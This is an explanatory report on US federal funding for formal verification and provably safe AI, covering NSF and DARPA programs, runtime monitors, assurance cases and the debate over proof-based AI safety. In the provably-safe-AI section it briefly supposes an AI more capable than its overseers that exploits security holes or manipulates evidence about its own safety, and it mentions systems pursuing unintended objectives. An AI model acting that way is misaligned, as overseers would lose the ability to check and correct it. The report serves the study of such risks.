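# NSF Formal Methods in the Field and US Government Funding for Provably Reliable AI

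## Formal verification and the Formal Methods in the Field program

Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF) was a grant program of the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Between 2018 and 2025, it invited proposals from teams to build computer systems with provable guarantees, including networks, operating systems and systems that use machine learning. Formal methods use logic and mathematics to specify, design and check computer systems. Formal verification, the strictest of these methods, proves that a mathematical model of a system meets a specification in every case the model covers, whereas testing checks only the cases that someone runs.

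Formal verification has drawn attention beyond computer engineering because some AI researchers propose allowing powerful AI only if it comes with a mathematical proof of safety. The US government has funded the underlying techniques for years through FMitF and related programs at NSF and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. How much of that work could apply to advanced AI depends first on what a formal guarantee consists of.

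### What a formal guarantee consists of

A formal guarantee has four parts. The specification φ states precisely what the system must or must not do. The system model M describes the system in mathematical terms. The environment model E describes its surroundings, such as the inputs that may arrive or the physical objects nearby. The proof shows that the system, as modeled, meets the specification in every environment that fits the environment model, which is written M ∥ E ⊨ φ.

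Binary search is a short enough program to show all four. It looks for a number x in a list of n entries, a[0] to a[n−1]. The specification is that it returns a position where x appears, or reports that x is absent. The environment model is that the entries are in ascending order and nothing changes them during the search. The program keeps two markers, lo and hi, starting at the two ends of the list. On each pass it computes the midpoint, mid = ⌊(lo + hi)/2⌋, and compares a[mid] with x. If they are equal, it returns mid. If a[mid] is smaller than x, it moves lo to mid + 1; if a[mid] is larger, it moves hi to mid − 1. Once lo has passed hi, it reports that x is absent.

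The proof uses an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Here the invariant is that if x is in the list, its index is between lo and hi, inclusive. This is true at the start. Because the list is in ascending order, if a[mid] is smaller than x, so is every entry before it, and the program can discard a[mid] and those entries without losing x. The same reasoning lets it discard the upper half when a[mid] is larger than x. The range shrinks by at least one entry per pass, so the search must end, and if it ends with an empty range, x is not in the list. The proof covers lists of every length, which testing cannot do.

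The proof's premises can still fail. Given an unsorted list, the program will miss numbers that are present, because the environment model was false. A user who needs the first of several equal entries may get the third, because the specification didn't require the first. Errors in the system model can be harder to notice. The proof treats lo and hi as whole numbers with no upper limit, but a 32-bit integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. In a list of 1.5 billion entries, a search that moves into the upper half adds about 750 million to 1.5 billion when calculating the midpoint. The sum exceeds the limit, and on many machines it wraps around to a negative number, which is not a valid position in the list. In each of these cases the proof is correct, but it is about something slightly different from the program in use. If an engineer puts 32-bit integers into the model, the proof will fail at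 the midpoint calculation, and the engineer can fix the program by computing lo + ⌊(hi − lo)/2⌋ instead.

The same premises are much harder to supply for a learning-enabled system, which is one with at least one component produced by machine learning. Unlike a sorted list, a pedestrian in a camera image has no exact definition, and neither does the range of streets where a car may have to recognize one.

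### FMitF's rules and budget

NSF created the *Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF)* program to address two problems it described in the first solicitation (NSF 18-536, proposals due in May 2018): many formal methods rest on assumptions that match no realistic system, and many practical systems lack basic safety and correctness guarantees. It attributed both problems to two groups of researchers working largely apart.

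To address this, NSF required every research team to have at least one lead investigator with expertise in formal methods and at least one with expertise in "the field", its name for the area of computing that was to benefit. In the example above, a logician can prove the invariant, but it may take someone who knows the machines to point out that their integers have a limited range. NSF also required a plan for how the two sides would collaborate, and it wanted advances in both areas. It excluded projects that only applied existing formal methods, as well as theoretical work that wasn't grounded in a realistic problem. The long-term aim was systems that are correct by construction, meaning that the design process itself produces a proof that the system meets its specification.

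The first solicitation covered four fields: computer networks, cyber-human systems, operating and distributed systems, and machine learning. Machine learning remained eligible in every later solicitation. For that field, NSF wanted methods to "characterize boundaries of behavior" and verification techniques that could give assurances of safety, correctness and fairness. The second solicitation, NSF 18-596, added hybrid and dynamical systems, in which digital controllers interact with continuously changing physical processes. NSF replaced that field with embedded systems in NSF 19-613 and renamed cyber-human systems in NSF 20-613. NSF 22-618 opened the program to any other area of computing that had no established formal-methods community, and the last solicitation, NSF 24-509, dropped that condition.

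The program grew from one kind of grant to three. Track I funded research. Track II, added in the second solicitation, funded turning research prototypes into tools that an identified group of early users would adopt. Track III, added in the last solicitation, funded teaching material.

| Solicitation | Deadlines | Eligible fields | Cap per project | Expected awards | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
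| NSF 18-536 | May 2018 | Four | Research $1,000,000 | 8 | $8 million |
| NSF 18-596 | January 2019 | Five | Research $750,000; tools $100,000 | 12 + 10 | $10 million |
| NSF 22-618 | February 2023 | Five, plus areas without a formal-methods community | Research $750,000; tools $100,000 | 12 + 10 | $10 million |
| NSF 24-509 | February 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Any area of computing | Research $1,000,000; tools $150,000; education $250,000 | 9 + 7 + 2 | $10.5 million |

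The final announced budget of $10.5 million is about what the awards would total at their caps. Nine research awards at $1 million each come to $9 million, seven tool awards at $150,000 each come to $1.05 million, and two education awards at $250,000 each come to $0.5 million, for a total of $10.55 million. Research makes up about 85 percent of that total. The research budget was also $9 million in 2019, when NSF expected to divide it among twelve projects, so the higher cap meant fewer, larger projects with no more research money overall. A $1 million project that ran the full four years had an average of $250,000 a year for at least two investigators and their students.

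The program had eight deadlines between 2018 and 2025. If the 2020 to 2022 rounds each offered $10 million, like the rounds just before and after them, NSF offered about $79 million in total across all fields.

### How much of it concerned learning systems

*Formal Methods at the National Science Foundation* (Amla, 2019), a slide presentation by an NSF program director, includes ten FMitF projects among its examples of funded work. Three concern networks, three concern operating systems, and two fall under AI and machine learning. The other two are a verified hypervisor (the software that lets one computer run several virtual machines) and a project on highly automated vehicles on highways. These are selected examples, not a full list, but they suggest that a minority of projects in the first two rounds involved learning systems.

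The machine-learning projects also differ in what they could prove. Award 1918211, on explainable machine learning, set out to construct short, readable programs that explain a trained model or one of its decisions. Such an explanation helps a person inspect the model but does not by itself establish that the model meets a specification. Award 1837129 concerned probabilistic programs, which compute with uncertain quantities, and used techniques from model checking, the systematic exploration of every state a system can reach. Two later awards come closer to guarantees for learned components. Award 2319242 deals with neural-network verification for power grids, and award 2525293, which began in September 2025, deals with verifiable robot learning.

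NSF funded some of the central work on verifying neural networks outside Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF). Amla lists award 1814369, for "certifiable verification of large neural networks", under Software and Hardware Foundations, one of the core programs of NSF's computing directorate. The award aimed to make Reluplex, an early algorithm for proving properties of neural networks, work on larger networks and guarantee the correctness of its answers. The same program funded award 1900676, on designing deep neural networks so that verification becomes feasible. An early-career grant, 1845194, covered decision procedures for physical systems under AI control. The total of FMitF grants is therefore a poor measure of NSF's spending on verified AI, since it leaves out all three awards and includes a good deal of work on computer networks and operating systems that involved no learning.

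### Obstacles the grantees named in 2024

FMitF's grantees met in Iowa City on November 12 and 13, 2024. The event's web page, *Formal Methods in the Field PI Meeting* (University of Iowa, 2024), lists identifying challenges to the broader adoption of formal methods as one of the meeting's goals. Kosaian, Morris and Tinelli (2025) report in *2024 NSF Formal Methods in the Field PI Meeting Breakout Sessions Summary* that the discussion groups on AI repeatedly raised scalability, because formal methods cannot yet handle systems as large as those AI developers build. One group proposed working on surrogate problems, which would be more tractable and might win over AI researchers. The groups also said it was difficult to formally specify what an AI system should do, to formally represent information for AI, and to verify physical systems with AI components.

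These problems affect all four parts of a guarantee. Scale makes the proof difficult, and desired behavior is hard to specify. The group on cyber-physical systems also raised problems with models, citing uncertain, changing environments and gaps between verified models and the real systems they represent. Kosaian and colleagues explain that verification often cannot handle a full model of a complex system and has to use a simplified one, which creates a considerable risk that the verified model does not describe the real system accurately enough.

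Two of the suggestions for AI would narrow the goal of verification. One was to analyze what a system is most likely to do instead of everything it could do, so the results would be claims about probabilities. The other was to verify individual components, such as numerical optimization routines, though even a complete proof about a component may not establish how the trained system behaves.

Other obstacles involved people and money. Few researchers learn both formal methods and AI, and formal methods are rarely taught to undergraduates. A group on networks noted that it had no core members from networking, although NSF required every research project to send someone from its field. Groups on systems asked how to fund "the next Dafny", referring to a programming language with a built-in verifier. The cyber-physical group's model was the French research institute INRIA, which had supported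 the theorem prover Rocq continuously for more than a decade. The group said FMitF's tool grants, which ran for two years at most, did "not go far enough".

The researchers' technical complaints are stronger evidence than their request for longer grants, because they depend on grants, while in the complaints they are specialists admitting the limits of their own methods. However, the summary only records discussion and contains no measurements of how large a system the methods could handle.

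### Archiving, and where the money went

The program no longer accepts proposals. NSF's *Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF)* page is marked "Archived" but gives no date. The best evidence for the date is *Formal Methods in the Field* on HigherGov, a commercial site that copied the record from the federal portal Grants.gov. The copy lists a posting date of June 6, 2025 and an archive date of June 7.

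The archiving came eight months before the deadline of February 17, 2026, and the competition almost certainly did not take place. NSF does not seem to have announced a cancellation, but when Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, asked about another archived program, a fellowship for geoscientists, an NSF spokesperson replied that the solicitation "has been archived and will not have a competition this fall". Archiving did not stop awards from the last round. The robot-learning project began three months after the archiving and could run until 2029 if it lasts the maximum four years.

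NSF gives no reason for the decision on its page, but the decision came during a period of consolidation. In spring 2025, Eos had relayed a report in *Science* that NSF planned to abolish its divisions and reduce the number of programs within them. On July 25, seven weeks after the archiving, NSF issued *Future Computing Research (Future CoRe)* (2025; NSF 25-543), a single solicitation for eleven computing programs. It replaces three earlier solicitations, which covered the core computing programs, Cyber-Physical Systems, and Smart and Connected Communities. FMitF's solicitation is not one of the three, so Future CoRe is not formally FMitF's successor.

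Future CoRe still includes verification. One of its eleven programs, Software and Hardware Foundations, covers the "design, verification, operation, utilization and evaluation" of hardware and software. Teams may also submit work that spans two programs, such as verification and machine learning. An award can be up to $1 million over four years, the same limit as for an FMitF research grant. Future CoRe offers up to $280 million a year for as many as 600 awards, making it more than 25 times as large as FMitF was.

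NSF no longer earmarks money for formal methods. It reserves none of the $280 million for them, so verification proposals now compete with other software and hardware research. Formal methods researchers don't have to find a partner who knows the application, and in the same document NSF dropped the requirement for collaboration plans from its core programs. Future CoRe has no equivalent of the small grants for turning a prototype into a usable tool, which the grantees in Iowa had already thought too small.

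A few months later, NSF reorganized its computing directorate as part of an agency-wide restructuring announced on December 15, 2025. In a letter to researchers, NSF (2026) listed six new sections that replaced the old divisions, including Software and Systems Foundations, Computing and AI Foundations, and Cyber, Physical and Intelligent Systems. Three of the old divisions had run FMitF together. NSF assured researchers that they would find familiar programs "in their logical location", but the letter did not mention FMitF. NSF also gave program officers more discretion over how many reviews a proposal needs before a decision.

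No replacement has appeared since. NSF's *Future Computing Research* listing on Grants.gov still showed the solicitation as open in May 2026, with a target date in September. NSF's *August 2026 Notices of Funding Opportunity for Foundational Research* (2026) included twelve new calls. The only one from the computing directorate was Expeditions in Computing, a program for large, ambitious projects in any area of computing. Researchers may also receive less than the amounts on offer. Van Deelen (2026), citing the monitoring project Grant Witness, reported that NSF had so far made one-eighth as many new grants in 2026 as in 2025, although its budget was 3 percent smaller.

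## What counts as a guarantee in the other US programs

NSF required every FMitF research project to advance formal methods. The other US programs that fund assurance for learning systems have no such rule, and they differ in what they accept instead of a complete proof.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) was an NSF program with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. NSF planned to spend $20 million on it, half in each year, in partnership with the philanthropic organizations Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program. It listed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI and said the purpose was to find ways to guarantee the safety of machine learning systems.

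In its 2023 solicitation *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, NSF wrote that formally proving that learned components are safe for all possible inputs "may be difficult, if not impossible". It also considered testing on a fixed set of examples insufficient. It proposed that researchers would often have to establish safety on systematically generated data from realistic but "appropriately pessimistic" operating environments. It accepted experiments, mathematical proof or both as evidence.

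Let f be the system, φ the safety property and X the set of possible inputs. A worst-case guarantee means that φ(f(x)) holds for every x in X. A statistical guarantee means that φ(f(x)) holds with probability at least 1 − δ when x is drawn from a particular distribution D, such as the inputs seen in a year of ordinary driving.

A system with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent would have about a 5 percent chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of passing 3,000 independent trials without a failure. A tester who sees no failures in that many trials can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent, which still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million uses. If all the trials took place in summer, the result also does not cover operation in snow. SLES grantees and other researchers discussed these limits at a meeting organized by Rajeev Alur at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025.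 The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) warns that probabilistic guarantees can miss rare events and rely on assumptions about inputs that may not hold in practice. Worst-case guarantees account for rare events but also need assumptions about the environment.

NSF required every SLES applicant to state those assumptions. A proposal had to describe the learned components and justify their use. It also had to state in plain English what safety meant for the whole system, explain why that safety mattered, and identify the environmental assumptions under which the system would be safe. Applicants had to provide techniques for establishing "the degree to which" the system had the safety property, and a plan for validating those techniques through simulation, prototypes and integration with actual systems. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked a required section.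 Projects above $800,000 had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system.

The safety property corresponds to the specification in a formal guarantee, and the environmental assumptions correspond to the environment model. "Degree" has no counterpart, because a proof either establishes a property or doesn't.

The property also had to be end-to-end, so showing that a neural network usually classifies images correctly was not enough. In one of the funded projects, for example, Deep-REAL's *Safe Learning-enable System for Autonomous Vehicle* describes three sources of danger in a self-driving car: the model may extrapolate badly in an unusual situation, the hardware may develop a fault, or the operating system may deliver a correct decision too late.

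NSF did not expect applicants to foresee every hazard, so it wanted two further kinds of research. One was monitoring for "unknown unknowns", including after deployment. The other was inspecting a learned model's internal logic and changing it directly. Inspection might reveal behavior that no test of inputs and outputs would find. NSF's list of undesirable behaviors included "competently achieving unintended objectives", a central worry in research on advanced AI. This failure is hard to catch by measuring performance because the system performs well while pursuing the wrong objective.

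NSF excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better accuracy. It also excluded research on securing systems against attackers.

### What the SLES grants study

In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, slightly more than the $10 million and nine awards it had planned. Most of the projects concern machines or infrastructure. Princeton researchers are developing a supervisor that monitors a robot's actions and intervenes when necessary. A Virginia project searches for rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software fails. Virginia Tech and Berkeley are studying power systems. A team from Nebraska and Augusta is working on verification. According to Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, the team will develop a new specification language for this work,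 called probabilistic star temporal logic. Temporal logics express requirements about the order and timing of events, such as "the car stops before it reaches the crossing".

The word "conformal" in the title of a University of Pennsylvania project refers to conformal prediction, a way to get a statistical guarantee without analyzing the inside of a network. For example, an engineer might record 99 errors in a network's distance estimates and sort them by size. If the 95th smallest is 0.8 meters, there is at least a 95 percent chance that the next error will be at most 0.8 meters, provided the new measurement is made under the same conditions as the old ones. The method's great advantage over proof is that it works for a network of any size.

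Only one of the 11 projects clearly concerns large general-purpose models. In it, Harvard researchers are seeking theoretical assurances and fail-safes for "generative AI technologies like ChatGPT". A second project, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, probably does too, since it concerns "AI-based sequential generation" and language models generate text sequentially. Some of the other projects' methods may also apply to large models, such as a Wisconsin project's methods for detecting data unlike anything in a model's training set.

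The workshop report suggests two explanations for this imbalance. The first is that most SLES investigators came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods. To broaden the group, the organizers invited researchers in machine learning theory and natural language processing to the workshop. The second is that safety is less well defined for a chatbot than for a robot. An engineer can specify that a drone must not hit the ceiling, but "no harmful advice" has no comparable definition. NSF's rules did not cause the imbalance, since its definition of a learning-enabled system included foundational systems that others would later apply in many fields.

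The workshop report confirms that NSF also selected investigators in 2024 but gives no total for that round. The awards that began that year continue the emphasis on machines. University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* records a grant of $1,499,417, almost the maximum, for robots that help older people at home. CPS-VO, a website for researchers on cyber-physical systems, lists a George Mason University project that tests and repairs the software of autonomous vehicles in near-collisions. The abstract for a third award, on control systems, is CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, which proposes to combine learning that uses a mathematical model of the system with learning that does not.

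In practice, the philanthropic money therefore had less to do with advanced AI than its classification suggests. Open Philanthropy gave it because of risks from advanced systems, but researchers spent most of the first round on robots, vehicles and power grids.

### Continual assurance at DARPA

DARPA announced Assured Autonomy in 2017 because existing safety standards were mostly written for systems with a human operator and assumed that a system stops learning once it is in service. If a vehicle keeps learning, its controller changes, and a proof about an earlier version may no longer apply.

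The stated goal of DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* is "continual assurance" for learning-enabled cyber-physical systems, which are machines with learned components that act in the physical world. Engineers provisionally establish at design time that the machine is safe and works correctly. They then monitor, update and evaluate that assurance in operation as the machine and its surroundings change.

Putting this into practice requires a proof, a runtime monitor and an assurance case. A runtime monitor is software that watches a deployed system and signals or intervenes when an assumption or safety limit fails. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. Anyone who updates a safety argument needs a record of which claims depend on which evidence, although DARPA does not use the term "assurance case" in its program description.

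An aircraft taxiing along a runway illustrates how they fit together. Suppose a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centerline, y, from camera images, and a controller steers using the estimate ŷ. At design time, engineers prove that the aircraft stays within 5 meters of the centerline as long as |ŷ − y| ≤ 1 meter. They cannot prove that the network is always that accurate, so they have to assume it. In operation, the monitor checks for signs that the assumption has failed, such as a camera image unlike those the engineers used to measure the network's accuracy, and stops the aircraft if it detects one. The assurance case is the argument that the aircraft is safe because either the assumption holds and the proof applies, or the monitor stops the aircraft in time. If the monitor raises many alarms in heavy rain, the engineers have to withdraw the claim for heavy rain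 or find new evidence for it.

Under this arrangement, the aircraft can still be unsafe, either because stopping is itself dangerous or because the monitor misses a failure. Missed failures are the harder problem because the monitor has no access to the true distance y. If it did, the aircraft would not need the network. The workshop report describes the same limit as a lack of ground truth for runtime monitoring.

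In DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), the agency described three groups of teams, each working with a different vehicle:

- The University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT worked with Boeing on a small test aircraft. They combined VerifAI, a design toolkit based on formal models and specifications, with a safety method that takes over when the system detects an anomalous input.
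- HRL Laboratories worked with the US Army on a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. It produced computer-checked proofs about mathematical models of the learned components, and a monitor that measured how far the system deviated from those models.
- Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an undersea vehicle that inspects structures on the seafloor. Vanderbilt's toolchain covered the training, evaluation and verification of learned components.

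HRL's design is the clearest example of continual assurance, because its monitor tests the premise its proofs depend on. In the binary search example, that would be like checking during the search that the list is still sorted.

DARPA's program description gives no budget or end date. The first phase took 18 months and had ended by January 2020, when DARPA was planning a second. The Pentagon's test and evaluation office (DOT&E) still listed the program in May 2022, in *Assured Autonomy* (2022). However, that entry largely repeats DARPA's description, so it is weak evidence that research was still under way.

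### Attackers and physical machines

Another NSF program, Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC), was meant to protect systems against attackers. NSF has renamed it Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace. Protection against attackers was not a goal of SLES or Assured Autonomy, and FMitF had covered attacks only as part of a system's general correctness.

An attacker can undermine a statistical guarantee by choosing the inputs. A system that fails once in 10,000 ordinary cases will fail every time if someone finds a failing case and repeats it. Security researchers therefore begin with a threat model, which states what an attacker knows and can do. NSF asks that every research proposal to its *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)* program describe the risk, malicious intent or threat model it addresses. The agency prefers research whose principles hold up against "strong,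 adaptive attackers". Accepted approaches include formal methods, cryptography, game theory and statistics.

Under a common threat model for a neural network f that classifies images, the attacker can change each pixel of an image x by at most ε. A robustness certificate proves that f(x′) = f(x) for every altered image x′ within that limit, whether an attacker or a dirty lens produced it. The boundary between SLES and SaTC is therefore more administrative than mathematical. The certificate's usefulness depends on the threat model, and the workshop report criticizes pixel limits of this kind as narrow and artificial because real disturbances include rain, fog and physical changes to a scene.

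SaTC's largest award in this area was about $10 million in 2018 for the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, led by Pennsylvania State University. Part of the center's research was on formally grounded measures of how well models withstand adversarial inputs.

SaTC remains open. In a Grants.gov listing from December 2024, updated in October 2026, NSF gives expected funding of $60 million and a next target date of January 25, 2027. NSF planned about 60 research awards and 15 education awards, with a limit of $1.2 million per research award. In the solicitation, NSF tells applicants whose projects involve no malicious threat to consider other programs, including FMitF, which it has since closed.

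The Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS) program funds research on machines that sense and act in the physical world, so the environment model has to include physics. For example, a car traveling at speed v needs at least v²/(2μg) to stop, where μ is the road's friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 meters per second on a dry road with μ = 0.8, that is about 26 meters. On a wet road with half the friction, it is 51 meters, so a proof that the car always stops within 30 meters would hold only in dry weather.

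Learning makes such proofs harder because the machine's behavior may change as new data arrive. One CPS award, described in CPS-VO's *Safe Learning-Enabled Cyberphysical Systems*, funds a project that aims to develop verifiable systems that adapt to new situations. NSF is still making CPS awards for verification, including $600,000 over three years for a University of Colorado Boulder project that began in June 2026.

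CPS is now part of Future CoRe, the combined computing solicitation. CPS-VO's *NSF Solicitation Seeks Proposals to Advance Future Cyber-Physical Systems Research* describes two CPS tracks, one for new scientific principles and one for projects with defined user communities, such as emergency responders. All applicants must explain how the computing and physical parts fit together, give quantitative measures of success and describe how they will validate the results. NSF mentions formal verification as an opportunity but doesn't require it.

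| Program | Years | Money | Object verified | Evidence accepted | Attackers in scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMitF | 2018–2025 | $10.5 million in the last solicitation | Systems in any area of computing | Proof and other formal methods | Only as part of general correctness |
| SLES | 2023–2024 | $20 million planned, including $5 million from philanthropy | Whole systems with learned components | Experiments, proof or both | No |
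| Assured Autonomy | Announced 2017; listed in 2022 | Not stated by DARPA | Autonomous vehicles with learned components | Design-time analysis and proof, with monitoring in operation | Not a stated aim |
| SaTC | 2012 to present | $60 million a year | Computer systems, data and their users | Any rigorous method suited to the stated threat | Yes, as the main subject |
| CPS | 2009 to present; in Future CoRe since 2025 | Part of Future CoRe's $280 million a year | Machines that act in the physical world | Quantitative evaluation and validation, including formal verification | Yes, as one topic |

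The sums do not measure spending on verified AI. SaTC's $60 million also pays for cryptography, privacy research and teaching, while much CPS research involves no proof.

### Where federal money goes now

DARPA has a current program that seeks mathematical guarantees for AI. DARPA (2024) announced the program, Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), in May 2024. Unlike most SLES projects, it focuses on generative AI. In the call for proposals, DARPA acknowledged that methods for guaranteeing what AI systems can and cannot do, and when, "do not currently exist". AIQ tests whether mathematics, combined with better measurement and modeling, can provide them.

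DARPA's *AIQ* mainly addresses generalization. It compares current AI evaluations to quizzes for people and notes that a model's answer may change when someone rewords the question. A score of 95 percent on 1,000 questions therefore measures performance only on those questions. DARPA wants a mathematical basis for predicting performance on the questions users will ask. This would be a guarantee about capability rather than safety, because knowing how reliably a model can write working code does not establish that it will never write malicious code.

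NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* describes the program's two parts as rigorous foundations and the evaluation of models at scale. SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) records a May 2025 contract for SRI International. In December, the software company Kitware announced in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that it had a $3.7 million contract for testing and evaluation.

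Another DARPA program, CLARA, is closer to building systems so that people can check them. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, CLARA combines machine learning with automated reasoning because machine learning alone is difficult to explain and verify.

The newest program is AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF announced on June 1, 2026. It funds university research on the interpretability, control and adversarial robustness of AI for national security. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists 15 research challenges, which the agencies drew up with frontier AI companies and government users and will revisit every six months. For AI control, DARPA wants "strong, verifiable evidence" that a model's behavior is bounded, auditable and reliable. This evidence could include a proof but doesn't have to.

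AI Forge pays for short projects. EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative* reported that DARPA expected awards of about $750,000 to $3 million or more, for up to a year. The first cycle's limit was $1.5 million for 12 months, according to *About AI Forge* on the website of GovSignals, which runs the program's application platform. Computing costs are separate. At that limit, a team can spend six times as much per year as one with the maximum four-year FMitF grant. But it has only one year, and FMitF's grantees had already found two years too short to develop a tool.

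University interest in AI Forge has been strong, with nearly 130 responses to DARPA's request for information and 129 participating institutions listed by GovSignals. In August 2026 there were still no active projects. For the second cycle, the organizers added a fourth area, AI assurance. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists two challenges in this area, verifying scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise and maintaining "defensible mission assurance over time". The second is close to what DARPA called continual assurance in 2017, but AI Forge applies it to AI systems in general, while Assured Autonomy concentrated on vehicles.

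## The argument over provably safe AI

Provably safe AI is a family of proposals that would require a proof of safety before a powerful AI system could be run. None of these US programs imposes that requirement. Supporters and critics of the proposals agree on most of the mathematics but disagree about how much of the world a proof can cover.

### Proof as a constraint on more capable systems

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) start from the problem of controlling an AI more capable than its overseers. Such an AI might find security holes no one else has noticed, or manipulate the evidence about its own safety, but it could not prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want people to trust a proof, whether or not they trust the AI that wrote it.

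This only works if checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which must follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule. If there are ten options at every step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ candidates for a 100-step proof, but a checker examines only 100 steps. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a Python checker for the proof language Metamath. At 300 lines, the checker is short enough for a person to inspect.

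The proposed route to safe AI has three stages. First, an AI discovers a useful algorithm, as neural networks do in training. An AI then rewrites the algorithm as proof-carrying code, software with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a given specification. Finally, the hardware checks the proof and runs the program only if the proof is valid. The same kind of check could control drones, chip factories and DNA synthesizers, so a terrorist who wanted to design, make and spread a virus would have to get past a check at each step.

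The finished program would generally not be a neural network, because Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of language models too messy to verify easily. They expect little loss of performance, since they think the advantage of neural networks is in learning, and ordinary code could run the learned algorithm just as efficiently. An AI could write that code directly, or a second AI could extract it from the trained network using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. They acknowledge that the direct method may require artificial general intelligence (AGI), with abilities at human level, because the AI must be able to turn all its own knowledge into code. In that case, the method might become available only after the danger it is meant to address has already appeared.

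"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" supports its claim with Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. If a safety property has no proof, then some situation consistent with the axioms violates it, and a capable adversary may find that situation. However, a proof can exist without anyone being able to find it or write it down. A device with only 300 bits of memory has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, and the shortest proof of its safety might have to go through a large share of them. The lack of a known proof therefore does not show that a system is unsafe. But a clean test record is weak evidence of safety when an adversary is better than the testers at finding flaws, because the adversary may find a violation that they missed.

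### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a broader framework. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors, as are the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A guaranteed safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three parts:

- The world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. It is an environment model that has to cover every future effect relevant to safety.
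- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. Ideally, society would decide collectively how much risk to allow.
- The verifier establishes that the AI, or each of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model.

Without a world model, a verifier can show that a program never outputs a particular command, but it cannot show that nobody will get hurt. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

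| Part | Scale | Weak version | Intermediate version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0–5 | A trained simulator that no one can inspect (1) | Causal models that human experts have fully audited (3) | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law (4) |
| Safety specification | 0–7 | The intuitions of human judges (1) | Handwritten rules for limited properties (3) | Everything humans might want, in every context (7) |
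| Verifier | 0–10 | Improvised tests (1) | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever (6) | A sound bound on the probability of failure (9) |

Level 5 for world models uses no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. Only levels 8 to 10 for the verifier provide strong guarantees. A single system can combine levels, with a strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. The model can list everything a pedestrian might do instead of predicting what the pedestrian will do, and the verifier must then establish safety in each case.

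A bound is sound if the true probability of failure, according to the world model, is no higher than the bound. Unlike a failure rate from testing, it covers modeled situations that no one has tested. Dalrymple and colleagues count this as a guarantee because society can then require a definite level of safety, such as a maximum number of serious accidents per year. They compare it to civil engineering, where about 25 percent of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

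A bound can also account for doubts about the world model. If a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system meets its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, that bound is about 90 percent over 100 steps but only 37 percent over 1,000. Reaching 99.9 percent over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about one in a million. This is a good reason to deploy a system for a limited time and then verify it again, which they also suggest. Someone has to estimate ε from evidence about the world, because the proof can't supply it, and most of the practical objections concern that evidence.

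### Modeling the physical world

Critics with experience of real-world engineering point out that proofs apply to symbols, not to physical objects. For example, engineers used a formal tool to check the Perseverance Mars lander's onboard software for errors, but this did not establish that the landing would succeed or that no transistor would fail. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions. The critics expect any guarantees about AI in the physical world to cover only rough approximations of its behavior over short periods.

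They expect no strong guarantees for threats that are hard to model, which they think include most of the serious ones. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and predicting the effects of a new virus could mean simulating them for years. Misinformation may be even harder to model, because the harm from a chatbot's answer depends on who reads it and what they do next.

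Even a perfect set of rules needs data on the initial state of the world. When Google researchers mapped about one-millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that physics alone cannot determine whether a molecule is toxic, since toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. They would infer those facts from data and allow conservatively for uncertainty.

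Among their replies to the wider objection is that current physical theories appear completely accurate in the conditions where AI operates. That may be true, but the critics are mainly concerned with the difficulty of measurement and calculation, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect the computation to be immense. A better reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them.

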